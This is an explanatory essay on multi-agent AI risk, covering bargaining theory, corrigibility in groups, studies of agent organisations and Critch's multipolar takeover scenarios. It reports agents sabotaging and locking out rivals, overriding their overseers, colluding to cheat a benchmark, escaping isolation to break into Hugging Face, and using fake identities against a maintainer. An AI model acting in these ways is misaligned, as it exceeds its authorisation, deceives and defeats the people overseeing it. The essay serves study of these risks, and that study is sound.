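An agent that maximizes the total payoff will choose 10–3. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, selects 7–5. An agent that maximizes the worse-off principal's payoff will choose 5.5–5.5. All three rules have serious defenders. If A's agent insists on the largest total and B's agent insists on the best minimum, both principals get nothing, although every deal in the table would have been better for both.

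Each principal also has a selfish reason to favour a different rule, since A gets the most from 10–3 and B from 5.5–5.5. It can be hard to tell, even for the principals themselves, whether they favour a rule because they think it is fair or because it benefits them.

The agents may not even agree on which deal their own rules select. Two people's payoffs have no natural common unit, so someone could reasonably multiply all of B's payoffs by ten. The largest sum would then select the deal that gives B the most, and the best minimum would select the one that gives A the most, reversing their previous choices. The Nash product would still select the middle deal, which is an argument for using it, but A's agent may reply that it ignores how much each side really stands to gain.

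Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods that normally produce cooperation often failed when separately trained agents had learned different standards of fairness. An agent using a form of tit-for-tat can treat behavior that meets another agent's standard as cheating, and punish that agent for it.

Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one standard. For example, A's agent might ask for 10–3 but accept 7–5 if B's agent refuses. In their experiments, this increased cooperation but made the agents easier to exploit. If B's agent knows that A's will accept any of the three deals, it can pretend that only 5.5–5.5 is fair. They considered this trade-off fundamental, since the more standards an agent accepts, the more a rival can gain by being stubborn.

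### Remedies and their assumptions

**Program equilibrium**, which ARCHES used to study delegation, addresses the commitment problem. Tennenholtz's simplest program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another.

Cooperating only with a program whose text is identical is fragile, since an extra space in one program would make both defect. Critch's proof-based programs avoid this because they don't compare text. But every version assumes that each agent can read the other's code and that the code determines what the other does. In Clifton's example, two robots play by pressing buttons, and one robot's published program may return "cooperate" while its hand presses "defect".

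Even a perfect form of program equilibrium would not settle disagreements about fairness. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee alone, and all three deals in the example meet this condition. One program may demand 10–3 while the other demands 5.5–5.5, and each may refuse the other's demand, exactly as it was written to do.

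Clifton suggested that an agent demand a particular split rather than the whole prize, and commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side refuses. The split has to give both sides more than they would expect from a game of Chicken. Many splits usually do, so the agents still need a shared rule for choosing one. Clifton acknowledged that the method fails if they use different rules or have even slightly different estimates of the payoffs. A series of offers and counteroffers might tolerate these differences better than a single proposal.

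With **conditional disclosure**, an agent's program reveals private information only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. For example, country A could prove that it has a secret weapon by showing it to B, but B might then learn how to defend against it. A's program could instead reveal the weapon only if B's program commits B to responding with an acceptable offer. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, agents with this ability can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

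This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, because their buyer and seller could not prove what the bicycle was worth to them. The method needs facts that the other side can verify. An inspection might confirm how many missiles a country has, but there is no similar test of how much someone wants a bicycle. A buyer's agent could show the seller its instructions, including its maximum price, but a buyer who expected this would have reason to give it a lower maximum.

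**Safe Pareto improvements** depend less on the agents' ability to agree. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). Even if principals can't predict how their agents will play and don't agree on who should win, they may be able to change the game so that neither principal ends up worse off than she would have been, however the agents play.

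Suppose the two drivers in Chicken send self-driving cars in their place, both fitted with emergency brakes. A crash now damages only the bumpers, and each owner loses 2 instead of 10. Whether the brakes help depends on how the cars respond.

| Cost of a crash | How the cars drive | Games that end in a crash | Average result for each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | As in the original equilibrium | 1% | −0.10 |
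| 2 | As if a crash still cost 10 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 2 | In the equivalent equilibrium of the new game | 25% | −0.50 |

The owners are better off if the cars drive as before, but if the cars take into account that crashes are now less severe, each goes straight half the time and the owners do worse than without the brakes. So the owners must instruct the cars to treat a minor crash as a serious one, and each owner must be able to check that the other has done the same. The method makes the worst result less destructive but doesn't resolve the original conflict.

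Surrogate goals, a proposal Clifton credited to Tobias Baumann, apply a similar idea to threats. A potential target adopts an extra goal, such as protecting a worthless token, and treats threats to the token as seriously as threats to what it really values. An extortionist then threatens the token instead, and carrying out the threat does no real harm. This works only if the extortionist believes that threatening the token will be just as effective. Otherwise, it will threaten what the target really values. And if the token is easier to threaten, the target may face more threats than before.

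### How current models negotiate

Language models can already complete simple negotiations. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then agreed on 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone, and the employees exchanged the goods.

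This shows that agents can find deals, but not how many worthwhile deals they missed. The market was also friendly, and Anthropic hadn't designed it to be especially competitive. At least one failure was an ordinary one-to-one alignment failure, in which an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Three other versions of the market ran in parallel for research. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average, which suggests that Haiku agents missed deals a better negotiator would have found. Opus agents also got better prices. When Opus sold an item in one version and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken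 folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two versions and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People who can't tell that their agent got them a poor deal will also find it hard to tell when it missed a good one.

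Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, after accounting for the sellers' higher asking prices, on their sale price. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) found that style mattered more in a competition where people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played well over 100,000 negotiations against one another. Warm agents tended to do better on all the main measures, although dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share.

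Agents do worse when they must share a scarce resource without a market. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, against a single agent that served everyone. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Useful compromises were available, and the agents could message one another.

| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, no messages |
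|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The figures are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. Much of the loss came before any bargaining. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without the consent of those users' agents about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this.

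Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario. Opus 5 agents, though, spread value more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or GPT agents did. As in the three-deal example, which behaviour was better depends partly on whether one cares more about the total or its distribution.

An outside standard helped in a related test, in which four users each wanted a software fix included before a deadline and there wasn't time for all four. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, compared with just over 90% for a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority, and added a team leader that dropped the last fix at the start, the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the leader. The agents had not argued about fairness, so this doesn't show that a common standard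 would end a genuine dispute.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic created a sharper conflict in its 2026 study. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). None knew about the others at first. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work, blocked one another's access and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

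| Ending | Definition | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of whose runs ended by force or never settled |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part | Anthropic reported it in some runs |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a resolution | Mythos 5, with 98% of runs |
| Not settled | The conflict continues for the full four hours | Dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

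Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces after Mythos 5, according to *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of its runs one agent won by force before reversing what it had done and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic warned that more capable models may use force sooner.

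A truce could also have very different consequences for the users. In many runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest, comparing the program's performance in each language and letting the winner keep control. This resembles Powell's answer to indivisible stakes, since the program could use only one language and a contest was less destructive than a fight.

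It also shows how easily a standard of fairness can serve the agent that proposes it. In one run, the agent working in Rust suggested an objective test that it expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to be seen choosing measures that suited it. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up the tasks their users had set them.

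The bargaining succeeded, because the agents stopped fighting and agreed on a result. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues persuasively that the delegation nevertheless failed, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for without having any say. A user might accept defeat in a fair contest, but that was her decision to make. The agents also didn't know why each user wanted a particular language, so a speed test may have measured something that none of the users cared about.

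The sabotage is better explained by the agents' failure to ask a user than by a bargaining breakdown. Fearon's countries misrepresent their strength because they gain by doing so, but these agents had little reason to hide their instructions. A message to a user at the start could have revealed the contradiction. One-to-one alignment can also account for much of what went wrong. Someone who wants a program in Go presumably doesn't want her agent to attack her colleagues' work to get it, so an agent that does is not doing what she wants.

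Anthropic wrote that behaviour in a real deployment had inspired the experiment. But the experiment can't show how often such conflicts happen, because the researchers chose the contradictory tasks and gave the agents enough control over the machines to lock one another out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends removing such permissions and having the system stop work and consult a person when instructions conflict. Agents could not override these rules by agreeing among themselves.

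Such rules work best when the users share an employer who can choose a language. If the three users worked for rival companies, an agent that stopped to ask would only hand the dispute back to them, and their own bargaining could fail for any of the reasons that Fearon and Stastny and colleagues described.

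## Groups of agents with properties that no member has

When Anthropic's three agents sabotaged one another's work, an observer could identify what each agent did wrong. Other problems are visible only in the group as a whole. Developers mostly test one model at a time, but their customers may run many copies of it together. Whether the test results hold for the group depends on whether the property tested composes, meaning that a group always has it when every member does.

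Some properties compose, meaning that a group has them if all its members do. For example, a team of agents can't leak a password if no member has seen any part of it. But if two members have each seen half, the team has the whole password even though neither member does. Anderson argues that safety often fails to compose. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as willingness to accept correction, or have one that none of them has, such as a dangerous capability. Hammond and colleagues listed a version of this among their risk factors as "emergent agency".

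### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) studied when a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. They extended a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The action is worth the same amount to the agent and the human, but the agent is unsure what that amount is.

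Suppose u is equally likely to be 10 or −6. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows u and never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 5, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The agent therefore has a reason to wait.

Waiting is less attractive if the human makes mistakes. In the model, she approves an action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when:

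|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent defers to the human only as long as it is unsure enough about the action and trusts her judgement.

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it likes waiting at least as much as its other options when every other agent is off. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions, which consider only equilibria without randomising:

- It is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to wait.
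- In every Nash equilibrium, each agent likes waiting at least as much as acting or switching off.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. The table gives the payoffs, with system 1's first.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
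| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

System 1 is individually corrigible because, if system 2 is off, it gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. The same is true of system 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3. As in the Stag Hunt, each system's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If system 1 knows that system 2 will stay on, it should wait only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that system 2 will wait too. Each country could therefore test its own system alone and find it corrigible, and both systems could still act without permission.

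Agents can end up with an outcome that each considers worse than an available alternative, even when they aren't rivals. In the published version, one marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of an advertising campaign. Everyone shares the firm's profit, but each agent expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. By their own estimates, the agents would do better if both waited (0.39 and 0.40) than if both launched (−0.10 and 0.10). But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so the only equilibrium is for both to launch. An agent that waits gives the manager a chance to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

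Agrawal and colleagues proved that corrigibility does compose when the value of several actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agents' actions then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it still prefers to wait. They call this case a knife-edge. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent that expects its campaign to make 0.4 is within the limit of 0.5. If running both campaigns earns an extra 0.15, its own contribution rises to 0.55, and it launches whenever the other agent does. But an agent that expected only 0.2 would still wait, so small departures from a simple sum matter mainly for agents that were already barely corrigible.

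The marketing agents were barely corrigible too, and their manager makes many mistakes. When a campaign would lose 0.48, she still approves it about 38% of the time. If she never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than launching. The model also leaves out communication between the agents and assumes that they defer because they expect to gain by it. An agent that always waited, whatever it expected to gain, would be corrigible in any group. The manager can complain that each agent overrode her, so one-to-one alignment can describe the marketing failure, but testing each agent alone wouldn't have revealed it.

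### Organisations of agents

A team of well-behaved AI agents can behave worse than a single agent, even though its members might be expected to catch one another's mistakes. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, where they gave 12 tasks to both single agents and organisations of agents, all using Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model.

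In ten of the tasks, the managers, specialists and interns of an AI consultancy communicated by email to write a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank whose pursuit of profit led to discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. False stories attracted more views in the first, and treatment cost eight times as much as discharge in the second.

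The organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. The gap was partly because the single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from organisations also found the organisations' less ethical.

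Shen and colleagues traced much of the difference to the division of labour. A single agent had to consider the whole problem, and it always reasoned explicitly about ethics. In an organisation, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections contributed without raising ethical concerns. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including those agents. In the software team, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. One agent had written a balanced recommendation algorithm but approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

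The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies, with 3 to 16 agents and various structures, and found that the structure made little difference, while the choice of model mattered much more. The table shows how far organisations scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 48.3 | 4.5 |
| Sepsis treatment | 15.4 | 0.7 |
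| News recommender | 14.2 | 14.2 |

With Opus 4.5, the organisations also lost most of their business advantage in the first two tasks. Shen and colleagues found no consistent ethics gap with two OpenAI models, although one of them struggled to send emails in the right format. So training individual models better can remove the problem, but a developer can't assume it has done so without testing the organisation.

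These organisations were misaligned with their developer's rules, but not obviously misaligned with their clients, who had asked for profit. The test uses a wider standard than Christiano's definition, as with the vending-machine cartels.

### Fifteen simulated risks

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a wider range of group failures, including some among competitors.

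| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Exploiting incentives | Tacit collusion; monopolising a resource; avoiding unattractive tasks; withholding or distorting information; exploiting private information in negotiations |
| Poor group judgement | Following the majority; deferring to authority |
| Failure to adapt | Deadlock without an arbitrator; following outdated instructions; not clarifying ambiguous requests; duplicating work; abandoning assigned roles |
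| Other | Overusing a shared resource; hidden messages; distortion as information passes from agent to agent |

In the collusion test, three sellers with costs of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could message one another. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when they added a patient personality. With so few runs, chance could explain these differences.

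In another test, a team had five rounds to make sure that every task in a project had someone to do it. Some tasks offered less reward for the effort than others, and in 9 of 18 trials the team left at least one task uncovered.

In the monopoly test, three agents, A, B and C, shared one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but only 20 hours were affordable. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. Agent A did this in four of six trials and never chose B, which was already next. When the move was free, A and C tended to take turns and use all 20 hours, so B never finished. An $80 fee for the move shortened these alliances.

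This is unfair to B, but it is less clear that the system failed. If the agents had kept to the original queue, each would have completed its first stage and none could have afforded the second. The alliance finished two jobs, the most that the cheap hours allowed. Whether the group did badly depends on whether one cares more about finished jobs or equal access, the kind of disagreement that Stastny and colleagues described.

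The tests of group judgement come closer to showing a property that no member has. Groups drifted towards the majority's view even when the moderator initially opposed it. Agents also abandoned plans that met the required standards when a colleague with apparent authority preferred something else. Huang and colleagues found that warnings in the agents' instructions often failed to prevent exploitative behaviour when nothing in the environment enforced them.

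### Many copies of the same mistake

Groups of agents can also fail because their members are too similar. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each makes a serious mistake in 1% of situations. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents make one in each situation, and the rest can keep working. If the agents are identical and face the same situation, usually none of them makes a mistake, but one time in a hundred all 1,000 do. Each agent is equally reliable in both cases, so the company can't distinguish the two cases by testing one agent.

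Real agents fall between these extremes, but Anthropic found them surprisingly similar. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in a shared code project) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Several agents in a writing workshop independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Similarity did more harm in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the agents all defected at once.

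Similarity between agents helps when they need to make matching choices, as in Cat & Dog, and hurts when they need to make different ones, as with the branch names.

It also weakens any system in which agents check one another. Three reviewers that each miss 10% of errors will all miss the same error only one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten, as often as a single reviewer, if they always make the same mistakes. Using different companies' models only partly solves this problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance, especially on multiple-choice questions, but the correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

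Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Anderson is more worried about agents that share an environment, such as one company's code. If something in that environment leads one agent to misbehave, it may affect the others at the same time, including any monitors that are copies of the same model. He recommends always using a different model for monitoring, ideally one from a different family.

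### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

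The agents were trying to cheat on the test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a grader that they believed would look for cheating. The real grader checked only the answer, which most of the agents already had.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents in the test. But more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height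 of the attack took part.

Working as a group made the agents more capable. They specialised, shared discoveries and assigned one another work, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. This looks like loyalty to the group, although recruiters often approached agents with little time left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose.

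The group also changed what some agents were willing to do. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. But others left the message board because they considered the activity unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The second incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to an AISI statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, the agents took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible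 for 17 of them. In the most serious case, also quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

The group's contribution is less clear here. Anderson reports that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs and used accounts that other copies had created. But one agent pretending to be several people is not a group, and the worst behaviour may have been possible without a group.

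Neither investigation could measure how much the group mattered, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without contact with each other and compared the results. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

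### Were the groups really to blame?

One objection is that the agents were already misaligned individually. OpenAI's list of causes includes cheating and persistence on impossible tasks, which are familiar faults in single agents. Anderson accepts that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. An agent that reported an impossible task and stopped would not have looked for ways to cheat.

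This is largely right about how the OpenAI incident began, but it explains less about how the incident grew. The agent that waited for "GO" had recognised the problem and then let another agent overrule its judgement. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication generalised from training in which agents legitimately work together, and it is now teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That training changes individual agents, but a developer that considered only an agent and its principal would have little reason to do it.

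The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards for the test and was not running its usual monitoring, while AISI gave agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users' agents will do such things.

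A low chance that any one agent starts an attack is less reassuring when there are many agents. Suppose that chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Among 50,000 independent agents, there is still a 39% chance that at least one will start an attack. If that agent can recruit the others, how often agents join an attack matters more than how often they start one, and tests of isolated agents measure only how often they start one.

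A defender of one-to-one alignment can also treat the whole group as one agent. On this view, the group was misaligned with its principal because OpenAI wanted an honest test result and the group did something else. The approach works well for Shen and colleagues' consultancies, which have fixed members and produce one proposal for one client. Developers can test such an organisation as they would test a model.

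Treating a group as one agent works less well when nobody meant to create the group. OpenAI could not have tested the collective before it formed, and the collective's membership kept changing. The collective also did not act consistently like one agent, since members interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. When members serve different principals, as in the undersea cable example, treating them as one agent also leaves open whose wishes that agent should follow.

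## Multipolar failure: disasters with no single agent responsible

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company's test, and that company could investigate them and retrain its models. Other disasters might have no single agent responsible. Andrew Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) describes several scenarios in which AI technology kills everyone, although no person, company or AI system is the main cause. It attributes these disasters to processes that tend to lead to the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

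A group of friends walking to a restaurant shows both properties of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP). The walk is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead and the group still arrives. Critch pointed out that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it. He thought the same might be true of dangerous AI processes. Aligning or shutting down one system might not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the conditions everyone faces.

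RAAPs can also be useful. Critch's examples include competition between private suppliers of AI regulation, and the routines that keep unusually reliable organisations safe.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story expands the economic displacement scenario in ARCHES:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Software companies use it to make assistants for managers, who soon let the software run their staff directly.
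2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another until, as a group, they no longer need outside suppliers. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers at most of these companies.
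4. The companies sell people a wealth of cheap goods. They also switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without useful records.
5. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. It is hard to bring a legal case, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and the goods are cheap.
6. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies' well-defended factories. Industry gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

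Critch then changed who does what:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Managers first | The story above |
| Engineers first | Companies automate engineering first, and engineering software later produces the management software |
| Banks adapt | Some banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence |
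| Autonomous organisations | Programs that make deals and hold money without human managers do most of the work, and the story takes a few years at most |

In the last version, a company gives away bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Within 60 days, developers have used it to launch dozens of autonomous organisations, and by day 150 these have deals with almost every major company. After a year, one of them is building 100,000 free homes a day, and most people are delighted. Three of the organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. People lose everything, even though the three organisations bargain successfully with one another and divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting.

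In every version, automation increases and human control shrinks because companies are under competitive pressure to produce. Critch described this pressure as a control loop, which corrects deviations much as a thermostat does. If a company keeps its human managers, it loses business to faster rivals, and the average company becomes more automated anyway. Someone who identifies the loop can predict the trend without knowing which jobs will go first. Critch warned against treating the loop as an agent.

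The versions illustrate the idea well, but they don't show that a real economy would be this robust, because Critch chose the ending each time. Testing the claim would require changing the agents in a real or simulated market and checking whether the outcome stayed the same.

### Flash War

In a second story, countries A and B each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons. To deter an attack, each country promises to destroy the other if its system detects one. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human teams read the systems' reports and have public orders to retaliate. A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

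Putting humans in the loop doesn't prevent the disaster here, because the humans follow the same policy as the machines. Country A can complain that its system malfunctioned, which is an ordinary failure of one-to-one alignment. But the malfunction becomes a catastrophe because of the retaliation, which is exactly what both governments ordered.

Critch accepted that better detection would also help. If each country's system has a 1% chance per year of raising a convincing false alarm, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will do so over 50 years. If engineers reduce the yearly chance to 0.1%, the 50-year risk falls to about 10%. If the countries stop promising immediate annihilation, a false alarm need not start a war. A slower war would also give people more time to make peace, although Critch thought it could still end in extinction if both sides kept building robots to kill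 each other's citizens.

### Two explanations, two kinds of remedy

One could explain the Production Web by listing the agents that each contributed to the disaster. This suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against human extinction and loss of control. One could also explain it by the pressure to produce, which suggests reducing that pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch considered the two explanations compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body, and thought both kinds of remedy were valuable and arguably necessary. He acknowledged that nobody had worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

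Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the concept, explained it in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer. On this view, asking whether a market has monopolies, unions or effective regulators is more useful than asking what a particular company will do. He suggested that AI companies might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement. But antitrust law usually protects competition, and rivals who agreed to produce less could look like a cartel. Governments might therefore have to permit or impose an agreement to slow the Production Web.

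Two years before Critch's post, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed a similar idea, structural risk, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that people usually divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, and so look for one careless engineer or malicious user who could have acted differently. In many situations, though, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

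AI can make conflict more likely even if it works perfectly and plays no part in the fighting. For example, if AI helps countries track one another's nuclear submarines, a country may fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

Existing pressures can also make AI less safe. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project.

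*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) calls the idea essentially the same as a RAAP. Critch put more emphasis on the control loops that keep a process going and on how easily agents can swap roles. Neither idea implies that everyone is innocent, although Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, associated the word "structural" with cases where no specific person or organisation was at fault. The Uber engineers made an identifiable bad decision, but replacing them might not have helped if their successors had faced the same pressure.

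### A race between cautious teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such pressure could lead to disaster even if every team understands the danger. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

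A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more ability matters relative to cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and loss balance when:

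s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, teams take every precaution. The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
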